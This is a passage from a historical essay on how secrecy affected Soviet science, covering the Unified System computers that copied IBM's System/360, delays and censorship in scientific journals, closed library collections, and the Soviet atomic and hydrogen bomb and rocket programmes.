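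A conversion program can fix this fairly easily. Programs are a bigger problem, because each kind of computer has its own set of instructions. Suppose that factories need five programs, for wages, stocks and so on, and that each takes a programmer six months to write. If all the factories have the same kind of computer, the work takes 30 months. If they have four incompatible kinds, it takes 120 months, 90 of which go into rewriting programs that already exist. Each additional incompatible model adds another 30 months.

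Programmers can avoid some of this by writing in a common language, which a translation program turns into instructions for each computer. Kitov led the development of one such language, ALGEM, which hundreds of enterprises used. But somebody still had to write a translation program for every kind of machine, and differences between printers and tape drives caused more problems.

The designers knew about the problem. The American army captain Mark Gilbert collected complaints from the Soviet press in *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* (1980). In 1964 the newspaper *Izvestiya* criticised the computer industry's lack of central direction. By 1967 complaints about incompatible machines and duplicated effort had also appeared in print, but the duplication continued.

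Barriers between ministries do not explain the incompatibility very well either, because most of the computer factories and institutes came under one directorate of the radio industry ministry. Its head, Mikhail Sulim, was a computer engineer who wanted a common family of machines. He had the information he needed, but his factories and designers had their own plans.

Vladimir Levin, who led the first design for the common family, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that each factory director was producing his own computer and that the prospect of working together caused "great tension". The Minsk factory wanted to concentrate on its own small and medium machines. When it had to make the Vesna, a fast computer that Levin had helped design in Moscow, the factory treated it as something foreign. Designers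 also sincerely believed that their own machines had a future.

Some variety was useful, because nobody could know in advance which design would be best. The BESM-6 was among the fastest computers in the world when it appeared. But the factories kept making their own machines after it had become clear which design was best, and users gained nothing from having three different character encodings.

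### The decision to copy IBM

In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that differed in speed and price but could run the same programs. Two years later the Soviet economic plan called for a similar family, first named Ryad ("Row") and later the Unified System. The job went first to Lebedev's institute, which was busy with its own machines and sceptical of IBM's approach. In February 1967 the ministry gave it to Levin's design bureau instead, with six months to produce a preliminary design.

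A commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn had by then recommended adopting IBM's architecture so that Soviet computers could use the many programs already written for IBM machines. An architecture is the set of instructions and data formats that programs depend on, and engineers can reproduce it with their own circuits. Soviet designers lacked some of the documents and had no working System/360 to study, but Levin recalls that many ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals.

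The argument resumed in late summer 1969. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural computers and now ran the project's software work, wanted to switch to a similar family of computers made by the British company ICL and the German company Siemens. The Soviet Union already had some of these machines, and the Europeans were willing to help. Sulim, who had become a deputy minister, supported him. Their opponents replied that IBM had better software and that a switch would waste work already done. In December the minister decided to stay with IBM, and Rameev and Sulim left the project.

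Five East European countries joined the Soviet Union in developing the Unified System. An official claimed that the programme involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers. By the end of 1973 the countries had developed six computers and 99 types of printers, disk drives and other equipment. A post on the forum Scanalyst, *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, puts total production at more than 15,000 computers, compared with 355 of the BESM-6. The post is a weak source, but the Unified System was undoubtedly by far the larger programme.

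Programs did become easier to share. In 1975 the American company Control Data bought one of the new computers, an ES-1040 from East Germany, and loaded programs written for an IBM 360. According to Gilbert, the programs ran perfectly without changes. The programme also brought common standards for tapes, disks and punched cards, as Levin describes in the second part of his essay.

National interests still got in the way. Hungary and Czechoslovakia insisted on their own designs, so the "unified" system included two computers that were incompatible with the rest. As a compromise, the partners also agreed to plans in which different countries knowingly repeated some of the same research.

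In January 1969 the chief designers gave Ministry of Defence inspectors control over the final designs and technical documents for all Soviet models. Przhiyalkovsky, who became the programme's chief designer in 1977, grants that this improved reliability and made military and civilian models compatible. But it also made the computers heavier and more expensive, lengthened development, and hampered the exchange of people, documents and equipment with the other countries. The Ministry of Defence bought at most 20 per cent of the machines, so civilian customers paid the higher price for the rest.

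This is probably the clearest harm that military control did to civilian computing after 1955. Part of the harm came from restrictions on exchange and part from demanding technical standards, and only the first part resembles the harm done by secrecy. Przhiyalkovsky does not separate the two or estimate the harm, and he notes that nobody had published a serious analysis of the decision.

### Was it a mistake?

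Critics of the decision point out that the new computers were slow. In a conference paper on the history of large computers, Kuzminskiy (2023) notes that the early models were slower than the BESM-6, which was already in service. Even the ES-1052 of 1978, the top model of the first series, performed only 700,000 operations a second. He finds it understandable that Lebedev's institute did not support the plan, since the new machines were not meant mainly for scientific calculation.

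Using newly declassified documents, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude in *How IBM Won* that the Soviet leadership recognised in 1967 that its earlier efforts to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap with other countries was growing. The leadership then ignored other options that leading scientists had proposed. Bodrova and Kalinov attribute the choice partly to the "departmental approach", in which each agency pursued its own interests, and partly to leaders who did not understand how important computers were.

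Levin defends the decision, mainly because of the software. He writes that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to create a full operating system and its tools, and that copying IBM provided them at once. Dorodnitsyn told a government committee in September 1969 that all Soviet software together was roughly equal to what the Americans had in 1960. In tests, programs for the IBM machines needed only between a third and two thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on the BESM-6 or the Vesna.

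Levin also disputes Malinovsky's dramatic account of the 1969 quarrel, which relied on Rameev's memories. He argues that the IBM and European families were very similar, so the choice between them mattered little. The government never provided the foreign currency for a European licence, and ICL and Siemens later fell further behind IBM. Neither man is a neutral source, since Levin led the first design and is defending his own work, and Rameev lost the argument.

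The participants' positions are not always clear. Przhiyalkovsky writes that Dorodnitsyn headed the commission that recommended IBM's architecture in 1967 and was among those who confirmed the choice in December 1969. But Kuzminskiy writes that Dorodnitsyn argued against copying IBM in late 1969. He may have changed his mind and then given way, but settling this would require the records of the meetings.

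The critics are right about speed, and Levin has a good case on software. A physicist who needed the fastest possible calculation was better off with a BESM-6, while a factory tracking its stocks gained more from ready-made programs. The Soviet Union could have built a common family for factories and kept developing its own fast machines for science. To some extent it did, since it made the BESM-6 until 1987. A common Soviet architecture might also have worked, but the designers would first have had to agree on whose computer to use, then write millions of instructions of software for it.

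## Testimony and surveys: restricted publication, censored journals and repeated work

Scientists outside computing also complained about secrecy in letters to the leadership, in illegally circulated typescripts, and in interviews after they had emigrated. Soviet information specialists, whose job was to get documents to researchers, measured journal delays and surveyed readers. These sources cover much more of Soviet science than the computing archives do, but most describe delay and irritation, and few connect a delay to a discovery that came late.

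### Physicists who could not publish

The June 1947 list of state secrets covered all scientific and technical research until the work was complete and cleared for publication. Rules added in March 1948 made any "large" work in modern physics a state secret, without defining "large". In *Academic Science and Secrecy in the Late Stalin Period*, Bukharin and Karpyuk (2020) published letters in which Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and the president of the Academy of Sciences, raised the problem with Stalin.

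Vavilov's example was cosmic rays, the fast particles from space in which physicists were then discovering new elementary particles. Soviet physicists had published 18 reports on them in 1946 and 1947, and in the spring of 1948 about 20 more were waiting for a decision. Vavilov wrote that none of these contained a state secret by the criteria he proposed, and that physicists in the United States, England, France and Italy were publishing such results immediately. Scientists in several countries tended to make the same discovery independently within a few months of each other, so any delay lost Soviet science the credit. He also wrote that the research itself suffered, because other Soviet scientists could not use the new results in time and hardly anyone could criticise them. In the draft of a second letter he added that even very experienced people made mistakes in this kind of work.

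Vavilov had a stake in the matter, since the government had just put him in charge of the cosmic-ray research. But he is unlikely to have exaggerated to Stalin, because his brother Nikolai, a famous biologist, had died in prison in 1943. He names a field and a number of papers, which few other witnesses do, but he does not say how long the papers had waited or describe a mistake that outside critics would have caught. The loss of credit hurt Soviet prestige more than Soviet knowledge, because physicists in Moscow could still read the foreign paper that had come out first. Bukharin and Karpyuk think Vavilov's first letter had no effect.

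The same decrees affected mathematicians much less. Bukharin and Karpyuk looked through the Academy's main mathematics journal and found that its authors went on publishing, and citing foreign colleagues, for about five years. The citations nearly disappeared only around 1952. Foreign authors had more trouble. In 1948 or 1949 Glavlit turned down a Chinese mathematician's paper on linear differential operators because it did not know his politics.

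### From manuscript to print

By the 1960s the review of manuscripts had become routine. The political scientist Bruce Parrott described it in *Information Transfer in Soviet Science and Engineering* (1981), a study RAND prepared for the US Defense Department's research agency. He worked mainly from Soviet journals for librarians and information specialists. He also interviewed George Vladutz, an émigré who had worked from 1956 to 1974 at VINITI, the Soviet institute that indexed and summarised the world's scientific literature. Parrott covered only documents and left conversations between scientists to a companion report.

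When a researcher finished an article, the institute's director appointed three colleagues to certify that it contained no secrets. If they were unsure, they could consult the censorship rules, which the first department kept. The author then sent the article to a journal, where editors and referees handled it in the usual way. Before an issue went to press, the journal's censor had to approve it, which Vladutz estimated took one or two weeks.

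Soviet researchers had measured how long journals took to publish an article after receiving it, and Parrott collected their results.

| Journals | Average Soviet delay | Western delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Soviet and 12 Western biology journals, 1965 | 12.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Journals in spectroscopy, metallurgy and physical chemistry, late 1960s | About 12 to 15 months | About half as long |
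| Six journals of the Ukrainian Academy, about 1967 | About 18 months | Not measured |
| One journal of powder metallurgy, 1970s | Rose from 8.8 to 18.4 months in five years | Not measured |

These samples are small, and Parrott warns that nobody had surveyed Soviet journals as a whole. But their results agree, and a large American study found an average of seven to eight months for US authors.

Parrott blames the publication delays mainly on a shortage of journals. In 1961 the Soviet Union had little more than a third as many scientific and technical serials as the United States, though its research workforce was of a similar size. Paper was also short. In 1979 officials shrank about 300 journals and gave the 11,000 tons of paper they saved to popular magazines, especially ones for children. Parrott largely rejects censorship as an explanation. The delays were measured from when the journal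 received the article, after the institute had finished its review, and the journal's censor can account for half a month at most.

Parrott's argument holds for the months he could measure, but his method misses some of the effects of censorship. Nobody timed the institute's review. The averages also exclude articles that the three colleagues refused to certify, articles that authors never wrote because they expected a refusal, and books such as the computing textbook that Glavlit blocked in 1949. Parrott's printed sources had also passed the censor, so their authors could complain about paper but hardly about Glavlit. One pair of critics did mention the "significant period" that authors spent on "accompanying papers", which Parrott takes to mean the clearance documents. Vladutz's interview supports Parrott's view better than anything in print, because he was free by then to blame the censors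 and still thought they caused little of the delay at the journals.

Aleksey Levin reports in *Anatomy of a Public Campaign* that from about 1985, even an article with no classified content had to appear in a Soviet journal before its author could get permission to publish it abroad. If the Soviet journal took 12 months and the foreign one 7, foreign readers would wait at least 19 months instead of 7. Soviet authors could lose credit for their discoveries as a result, but the rule did not keep their work from other Soviet scientists, who would see it first.

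### Foreign journals with pages missing

Many Soviet scientists read foreign journals in censored copies. The best-known account is *The Medvedev Papers* by Zhores Medvedev, who had run a biochemical laboratory in Obninsk. According to a 1971 review in The New York Review of Books, Medvedev found that most Soviet subscribers to foreign scientific journals, including libraries, received photographic copies from which censors had removed anything suspect. The system covered about 500 journals, and the copies arrived about six months late.

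Medvedev was a careful investigator, though he had every reason to be angry. His institute had dismissed him, partly because he objected to interference with his post, and after he wrote the two works that make up the book, the police put him in a psychiatric hospital until well-known scientists and writers protested. To find out whether the authorities opened letters going abroad, he ran a test that others could repeat. He posted scientific reprints to nonexistent addresses in England, sealing one envelope with ordinary glue and another with a glue that steam could not loosen. The envelope with ordinary glue came back in excellent condition, and the other came back torn and patched.

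Other sources partly confirm Medvedev's account of the journals. Parrott's figure of about 500 titles comes from Medvedev, so there is only one estimate. The delay is better supported, because two Soviet information specialists put it at six months or more in a book published legally in Moscow in 1969. Parrott also describes, partly from Vladutz's knowledge of VINITI, how secret police officials there cut the journals before the institute copied them.

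The censors were mainly interested in politics. From the American journal *Science* they regularly removed articles on science policy, reviews of books about Russia and letters condemning American intervention in Vietnam. In October 1987 Vitalii Goldanskii, a member of the Academy, protested about such cuts in the popular magazine *Ogonyok*. The Scientist's *Soviet Scientist Raps Secrecy* lists three of the recent articles he said were missing from major journals, which were about nuclear energy after the Chernobyl accident, glasnost in Soviet physics, and Hungarians who wanted to make up their own minds. A reactor engineer might well have needed the first, but otherwise the cuts probably did little harm to research. The six-month delay probably did more, because it affected every page of the journal.

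Goldanskii also wrote that foreign journals were in great demand at technical colleges everywhere. This had more to do with money than with secrecy. The Soviet Union was short of foreign currency, and in the late 1960s it bought only about half of the scientific and technical books on sale abroad. Copying saved a lot of currency. The publisher of *Science*, for example, agreed to accept about $5,500 a year for 700 to 800 Soviet copies, when 800 ordinary subscriptions would have cost about $72,000.

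In 1974 the Soviet Union joined the international copyright convention, and VINITI had to stop copying most foreign journals. The government provided no extra currency to replace them, and the Academy's main library cut more than 900 subscriptions between 1975 and 1977. Scientists who had received late, censored copies now often received none. Libraries could still legally copy single articles on request, but they had too few copiers, and institutions needed the Interior Ministry's permission to buy one. In one survey of Moscow scientists and engineers, at most 8 per cent were unhappy with the Soviet indexes and summaries of published research, but 70 per cent were unhappy with the supply of the documents themselves.

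Foreign research reached Soviet scientists much later in some fields than in others. In Soviet journals of the mid-1960s, the foreign works that physical chemists cited were on average about four months older than the Soviet ones, while in optics they were four and a half years older. Both fields had the same censors, so censorship can hardly explain this difference. The age of a citation is also a poor measure of delay, since an old foreign paper may still be the best one on its subject. Location mattered too, with authors in the three main research centres citing 63 foreign works for every 100 Soviet ones and those in outlying cities citing 30.

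The late copies and missing subscriptions suggest that the Soviet Union often did not absorb published American research immediately, although Parrott noted that American policymakers often assumed it did. By censoring journals and limiting spending on them, the Soviet government lost some of what it could have gained from American openness.

### The closed shelves

Soviet libraries kept books withdrawn by Glavlit in separate stores called special collections. Glavlit's orders filled these quickly in the late 1940s. Siddiqi found that the special collection at the Lenin Library in Moscow, the country's largest library, grew from 36,500 books to 129,956 between 1948 and 1949. By 1985 it had more than a million items. At the largest library in Leningrad, 97 to 99 per cent of the items added to the special collection from the 1950s on were foreign.

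Under the 1973 rules of the Academy's library, a scientist needed a letter from their institute to read restricted books. The letter had to state the scientist's position and research topic, and the head of the institute had to sign it and add a round seal. The scientist also promised not to repeat in writing anything found there. The catalogue for ordinary readers did not list these books, so the scientist had to learn of a book elsewhere before asking for it.

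By the 1980s the special reading room of the Lenin Library had 43 seats and up to 4,500 registered readers a year, who borrowed about 200,000 items, or roughly 44 each. The service was slow and inconvenient, but it gave these readers access that only about 1 per cent of people had in the Academy's own libraries.

Most of the harm probably fell on the humanities. A survey of the Lenin Library's special collection in 1988 found that its main categories were banned Russian and foreign fiction, religious books, and works on philosophy, psychology and the theory of signs, with no natural sciences among them. Soviet philosophers could lose access to most of their field's modern literature, while chemists lost much less. The special collections are therefore mainly evidence of ideological censorship.

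### Unpublished reports

Much engineering knowledge never reaches a journal, so the Soviet government tried to circulate unpublished reports as well. In 1967 it set up a centre to register every unclassified research project in the country and to keep a microfilm of each final report. By 1975 the centre had 550,000 reports and dissertations.

Even so, many projects never reached the centre. One Soviet author stated in passing that institutes registered only 3 per cent of the projects they began each year. Parrott repeats this figure in a footnote, but neither the counting method nor the year is clear, and the figure seems too low for such a large collection, so it is safer to conclude only that many reports were missing. Institutes gained nothing by submitting reports, and some enterprises feared being asked for copies they had no machines to make. Secrecy also restricted access to the centre's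 bulletin of current research. Everything in the bulletin was unclassified, but researchers reportedly had to go to the first department to read it, perhaps because the full list would have shown foreigners what the country was working on.

Another agency, VIMI, handled classified reports. Parrott inferred from guarded Soviet descriptions that it also passed useful military results to civilian industry. From 1971 to 1975 VIMI received 13,000 sets of material and advertised two thirds of them, including several on lasers. An interested factory wrote to the institute that had done the work, which was supposed to send the documents within two months but often took longer. In 1975 factories and institutes obtained about 31,000 sets of documents this way, so military secrecy evidently did not stop all exchange with civilians. But VIMI could advertise only what institutes chose to send it, and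 its director complained that they showed little interest in helping other branches of industry.

### How much work did they repeat?

Slow journals and missing reports must have led some researchers to repeat work others had already done. Parrott was sure that this happened often and that the cost was high, but he wrote that the amount "cannot be calculated".

The closest figure for repeated work comes from patents. In 1966 Soviet examiners accepted only 23 per cent of patent applications from Soviet organisations. Parrott reports that they rejected the rest primarily because the applicants did not know about existing patents. If "primarily" means more than half of the rejections, at least 39 of every 100 applications claimed something already patented. The government then expanded its patent libraries, which had been concentrated in Moscow, and by 1973–75 the acceptance rate had risen to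 about 37 per cent.

This figure counts applications, so it isn't the share of Soviet research that went to waste. A rejected application might represent five years of work or one afternoon's idea, and most research never led to an application. The later figure also includes private inventors. It was similar to the rates in some Western countries, though lower than in the United States and France. The patents that the applicants had overlooked were also public documents. The figures suggest that people repeat less work when they can easily look up what others have done, but we can't tell from them how much repetition classification caused.

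Engineers who designed factories also duplicated work. They needed to know which machines they could order, but the official catalogues were late and often wrong. Each design institute therefore sent out several thousand letters and telegrams a year, and one corresponded regularly with about 1,200 factories. The institutes then compiled their own catalogues in editions of 20 or 30 copies. This was wasteful, since many institutes were collecting the same facts, but the facts were not secret. Soviet manufacturers had little reason to print good catalogues because they could sell whatever they made.

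Nobody, Soviet or Western, seems to have made a sound count of how much research Soviet scientists unknowingly repeated. That would require taking a sample of projects, finding earlier work on the same problems, and establishing what each team knew when it started, while excluding repetition that managers had deliberately ordered.

Engineers can mistake planned repetition for waste. Suppose the military asks two computing centres to calculate the same missile's trajectory so that each result checks the other. If each centre gets one trajectory in 20 wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 400 times, and even then their answers will probably differ, which reveals the problem. The second calculation doubles the work but is well worth doing. Compartmentalization may help here, because teams that never talk cannot copy each other's errors. But an engineer who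 hears years later that another centre did the same calculation might reasonably conclude that secrecy had wasted months of his work. Only the people who ordered both calculations would know that the repetition was deliberate, and they rarely emigrated, so interviews with emigrants would seldom include them.

### Emigrants and reformers

Western researchers interviewed emigrant scientists about military work. The scientists described an obsessive concern for secrecy, which had spread because the military was involved in so many institutes. But some had welcomed military sponsors, who brought extra resources. Their admission that they wanted the contracts makes their complaints about the rules more believable.

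The scientists who emigrated were not typical. Many had suffered under the Soviet system, and some may have felt that their new hosts wanted to hear how badly it worked. The authorities also often refused exit visas to people who had handled secrets, so emigrants probably knew more about the edges of military research than about its centre. This could bias their accounts in either direction. A university scientist who constantly ran into barriers might not know how freely information moved inside a missile institute, or how severe the worst restrictions there were. Vladutz is a useful witness because he spoke about an office where he had worked for 18 years, and because he played down the delays from censorship when he could easily have exaggerated them.

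In the essay *Militarization and Bureaucracy*, a visiting researcher who worked at Soviet institutes that did no military research also found that secrecy and restrictions on movement isolated the institutes and ministries from one another. The author adds that people had got used to minding their own business. This fits the other testimony, but the essay gives no examples, and the author is arguing that militarism ruined the Soviet Union.

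Reformers in the late 1980s had different motives. In *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, Tsypkin (1990) says Gorbachev introduced glasnost to revive Soviet society and rein in the bureaucracy. An official multi-agency research programme recommended relaxing the secrecy rules considerably. Attacking secrecy was therefore much safer for a scientist in 1987 than it had been for Medvedev, and secrecy was also a convenient explanation for any field that had fallen behind. The armed forces were biased the other way. Tsypkin thinks they defended secrecy out of habit and self-interest, since openness had exposed them to fierce public criticism. Goldanskii's protest holds up better than most from this period because he listed the articles he said were missing, and anyone with an uncut copy of the journal could check his list.

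Honest witnesses could also disagree because the rules varied from place to place and kept changing. In his 2021 article *Soviet Secrecy: Toward a Social Map of Knowledge*, Siddiqi compares Soviet knowledge to a landscape with high peaks, where the powerful held the most valuable information. Everyone else exchanged rumours, suspicions and conspiracy theories. Social and technological changes kept moving the boundaries despite Glavlit's edicts, a condition Siddiqi calls "stable volatility". It broke down in the 1980s, when more information came in than the authorities could control.

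Siddiqi's map does not show whether research went faster or slower in any area it covers. But because the rules kept changing, Vavilov's complaint is good evidence about cosmic-ray physics in 1948 and weak evidence about mathematics that year or physics in 1965.

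## Secret programmes that succeeded: the bomb, rockets and the closed cities

The physicists who built Soviet nuclear weapons worked under much tighter secrecy than Vavilov's cosmic-ray researchers, yet they tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a hydrogen bomb in 1953. Soviet rocket designers launched the first satellite in 1957. These results are evidence that secrecy does not always cripple research.

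| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| First hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1956 | November 1955 |
| First satellite | January 1958 | October 1957 |

### From a laboratory to 600,000 people

The Soviet bomb project grew out of open science. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes two Leningrad physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, who studied nuclear chain reactions before the war. They used a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material. Germany invaded in June 1941, before they could publish the result, and Soviet nuclear research largely stopped.

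Another physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942, and in September Stalin ordered a small research project, which Igor Kurchatov soon headed. A reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books doubted that Flerov's letter alone would have been enough to persuade Stalin.

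The bomb project stayed small for three years. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. In May Kurchatov and Lavrentii Beria, who had taken charge of it, asked for 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin created a nine-member Special Committee under Beria. The committee could draw on any part of the economy, and a new directorate managed the reactors and plants. In January 1946, when the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

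By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the bomb project in some way. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 were mining or looking for it in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 were working on building sites. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the nuclear plants.

The test of August 1949 shocked Washington, but it came two years later than Kurchatov had first promised. Uranium was scarce at first. Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945, and Kurchatov thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later the first plutonium reactor had to shut down for a year. Most of the known delays had causes like these, and better communication between laboratories would not have relieved the uranium shortage.

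### What the spies contributed

The first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed a detailed description of the design to Soviet intelligence. Khariton and Kurchatov were under pressure to work fast, so they chose the design they already knew about.

Khariton told The Independent that the stolen plans brought the test forward "by two or three years". His estimate is fairly credible because he had reason to play down the spies' contribution. *The Khariton version* (1993), which he wrote with Smirnov, rejected the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists deserved the credit. A senior Russian intelligence official conceded that the physicists had done most of the work, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*. But if plutonium was the main bottleneck, even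 good plans could have saved less time than Khariton thought.

Soviet officials held the intelligence so tightly that they sometimes failed to use it. In October 1941 a spy in London supplied a British report that concluded a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of enriched uranium. Beria suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report. Khariton and Zeldovich could have told him that the figure was close to their own unpublished one, but no Soviet physicist seems to have seen the report until Kurchatov read it about a year later. With the German army approaching Moscow, the government would probably have done little anyway.

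Kurchatov shared some of the stolen papers with Khariton and kept the rest to himself. Because he could not tell his teams where his suggestions came from, many of the scientists believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and they admired his intuition. According to some accounts, he compared their results with the papers in his safe and sent the theorists back to work if the numbers disagreed. This made them repeat calculations that the Americans had already done, but it also guarded against mistakes and planted information. The chemist Istvan Hargittai writes that the physicists found the work on the first bomb frustrating because they could not use their own ideas.

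### Inside the fence

In the spring of 1946 the government set up Khariton's weapons laboratory at Sarov, a small town with an old monastery that became the closed city Arzamas-16. Prisoners built much of the city, and residents lived behind a fence and needed permission to leave. In return, they had shops that were better stocked than most in the Soviet Union.

Some scientists joined the weapons work reluctantly. Andrei Sakharov, then a young theorist, had refused more than once to work on the atomic bomb. Holloway says people could decline if they did so quietly. In June 1948 the government gave the Academy's Physics Institute, which Vavilov directed, 48 hours to form a hydrogen bomb group under the physicist Igor Tamm. Sakharov was a member of the group, and the same resolution ordered that he be given his own room. He moved to Arzamas-16 in March 1950.

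Each nuclear plant had a secret police officer, called "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director. One of these officers told Khariton at a banquet that he received many letters denouncing Khariton but did not believe them. Khariton was Jewish and had taken his doctorate in Cambridge, his father had been exiled, and his mother lived in Jerusalem. An ordinary applicant with this background would have struggled to get a clearance, but Khariton ran the laboratory's science from 1946 to 1992. He was criticised in a personnel report for paying too much attention to professional qualifications and not enough to politics when appointing staff.

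Lev Altshuler, a physicist in Khariton's laboratory, openly defended genetics while the party was destroying it as a science. When a party group came to investigate him, Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed him. Beria asked whether it really did, and Altshuler stayed. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway argues from such evidence that the bomb "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy". In 1949 Stalin called off a conference at which ideologists had planned to attack modern physics. Bomb work often protected leading physicists from persecution, according to Physics World's *Stalin's scientists*. Yuri Orlov, then a student, remembered similar freedom in the Moscow University department that trained nuclear and rocket specialists, and Kowalski's *Atom bomb saved physics?* quotes his description of its "unheard-of autonomy".

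The historian Loren Graham argued instead, in *What Have We Learned About Science and Technology from the Russian Experience?* (1998), that money matters more to science than political freedom. Soviet scientists had done outstanding work under Stalin with generous funding, and Russian science fell into crisis in the 1990s, when it had much more freedom and little money. The two views are compatible, since the bomb physicists had both money and an unusual amount of freedom to argue about physics. Geneticists lost their field because the party banned its ideas, and more funding could not have made up for that. Political freedom also differs from access to information. A physicist at Arzamas-16 could not criticise the government or travel, but could hear at work about results that a freer scientist elsewhere would never see.

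Records suggest that scientists in the secret hydrogen bomb programme talked to one another a good deal. The title page of the main theoretical report of June 1955 listed 31 physicists, and according to its introduction, several people had submitted some of the ideas independently. Participants later disagreed about who had thought of the central idea. The programme also had more able people checking a single calculation than most open Soviet fields did. Groups at five institutes studied whether an early design could work, and a commission of seven, including Tamm and the mathematician Keldysh, reviewed the final one.

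### Two teams and a locked safe

A hydrogen bomb gets energy by fusing light nuclei, such as those of deuterium and tritium, heavy forms of hydrogen. The first Soviet design, the Tube, followed an American plan that spies had reported. An atomic bomb would ignite one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, and the reaction would spread to the other end. Zeldovich's group worked on the design, and Zeldovich was allowed to read the stolen documents. Tamm's group had to check the Zeldovich group's calculations without access to those documents.

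In the autumn of 1948 Sakharov thought of another design, the Layer Cake, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. His colleague Vitaly Ginzburg proposed a compound of lithium and deuterium as the fuel, because neutrons would turn the lithium into tritium inside the bomb. To judge how well this would work, they assumed that tritium reacts with deuterium about as readily as deuterium does with itself. It actually reacts many tens of times more readily, and Soviet intelligence had held data on this since 1945.

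German Goncharov, a weapons physicist with access to the Russian presidential archive, describes what happened next in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996). On 17 March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm and a member of Zeldovich's group see the data. Two officials objected that this would "familiarize 'extra' people with these documents", but agreed to send the numbers without naming their source. The numbers arrived on 27 April, twelve days after an American journal had published similar ones.

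For ten months Tamm's group relied on a guess while colleagues on the same project had the measurement, one of the clearest losses from compartmentalization in any Soviet archive. When Ginzburg recalculated, his fuel looked far better. However, he had already proposed it, and the loss probably did not delay the hydrogen bomb. In June 1949 a conference recommended further work, but Beria was preoccupied with the atomic bomb and made no decision until 31 January 1950, the day President Truman announced the American hydrogen bomb programme.

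Sakharov also did not know the design of the atomic bomb. His first report on the Layer Cake, in January 1949, dealt with flat layers of unlimited size. He learned how the Soviet atomic bomb used ordinary explosives to squeeze a sphere only in June, on his first visit to Sarov. Tamm's group then turned to a spherical Layer Cake squeezed in the same way, which became the bomb of August 1953. An earlier visit would very likely have saved some months of theoretical work.

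Isolation may also have helped, though Sakharov's idea did not depend on it. Tamm's group found a workable design without the American plan, while Zeldovich's group, which had the plan, pursued a design that could not work. This fits the theory that teams with different information try different approaches. But Edward Teller had thought of a similar layered bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, with full access to the work there. When Sakharov learned of the American ideas in 1949, he preferred his own.

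### Did the Americans give the secret away?

The Layer Cake released energy equal to 400,000 tons of TNT, about 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb, but was hard to enlarge. In the modern two-stage hydrogen bomb, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate unit of fusion fuel far more strongly than ordinary explosives can. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out this design in the United States in early 1951, and Soviet physicists did so in March and April 1954.

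Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argued in *The H-Bomb*, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in December 2025, that the Soviets could have learned how the hydrogen bomb worked from fallout. The physicist Hans Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent scientists could have deduced the strong compression from unusual heavy elements in the debris of the first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952. Bethe also believed that Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb could only have misled Moscow, because it described the design that failed.

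Later evidence supports Bethe on Fuchs and contradicts the fallout theory. Holloway reports that after the 1952 test, Soviet officials did not know how powerful it had been and were not sure it was a fusion explosion. By 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris, but he says they did not work out the design from it. In November 1955 the project's leaders inferred from the power of the American explosions that the Americans had probably found the same principle, which they would hardly have needed to guess if they had copied it. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, add that Russian security services would surely have claimed credit by now if they had stolen the design, especially since this would have discredited Sakharov, who became a dissident.

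Fuchs had handed over the idea of compression by radiation in March 1948, as part of the ignition system for the Tube. In *The Race Accelerates* (1996), Goncharov explains that Soviet physicists thought a simpler method would ignite the fuel, so they made Fuchs's version a backup and did not analyse it. They had a description of the key idea for six years without recognising its use, as the Americans did for nearly five.

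The Americans kept their method secret, but Moscow still learned from their tests that a powerful design existed. After the test of 1 March 1954, Soviet physicists reasoned that neither the Tube nor a Layer Cake could explain the explosion, which left a two-stage design. The Americans had also kept secret their calculations, made by the end of 1950, showing that the design behind the Tube would not work, and Soviet groups went on studying it until December 1953. American secrecy evidently delayed the Soviet project somewhat, though the Layer Cake had given it much of the fuel technology and theory it needed to catch up. Goncharov thinks the two countries were level by 1955, but he is a proud witness who spent his career at Arzamas-16, and the Soviet Union still had far fewer weapons.

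### Rockets

The missile programme developed in a similar way. In May 1946 the government created a special committee for rockets, and Soviet engineers began by studying and copying the German V-2 with the help of captured specialists. They launched their copy in 1948. In August 1957 Sergei Korolev's team successfully tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October the same type of rocket carried the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit.

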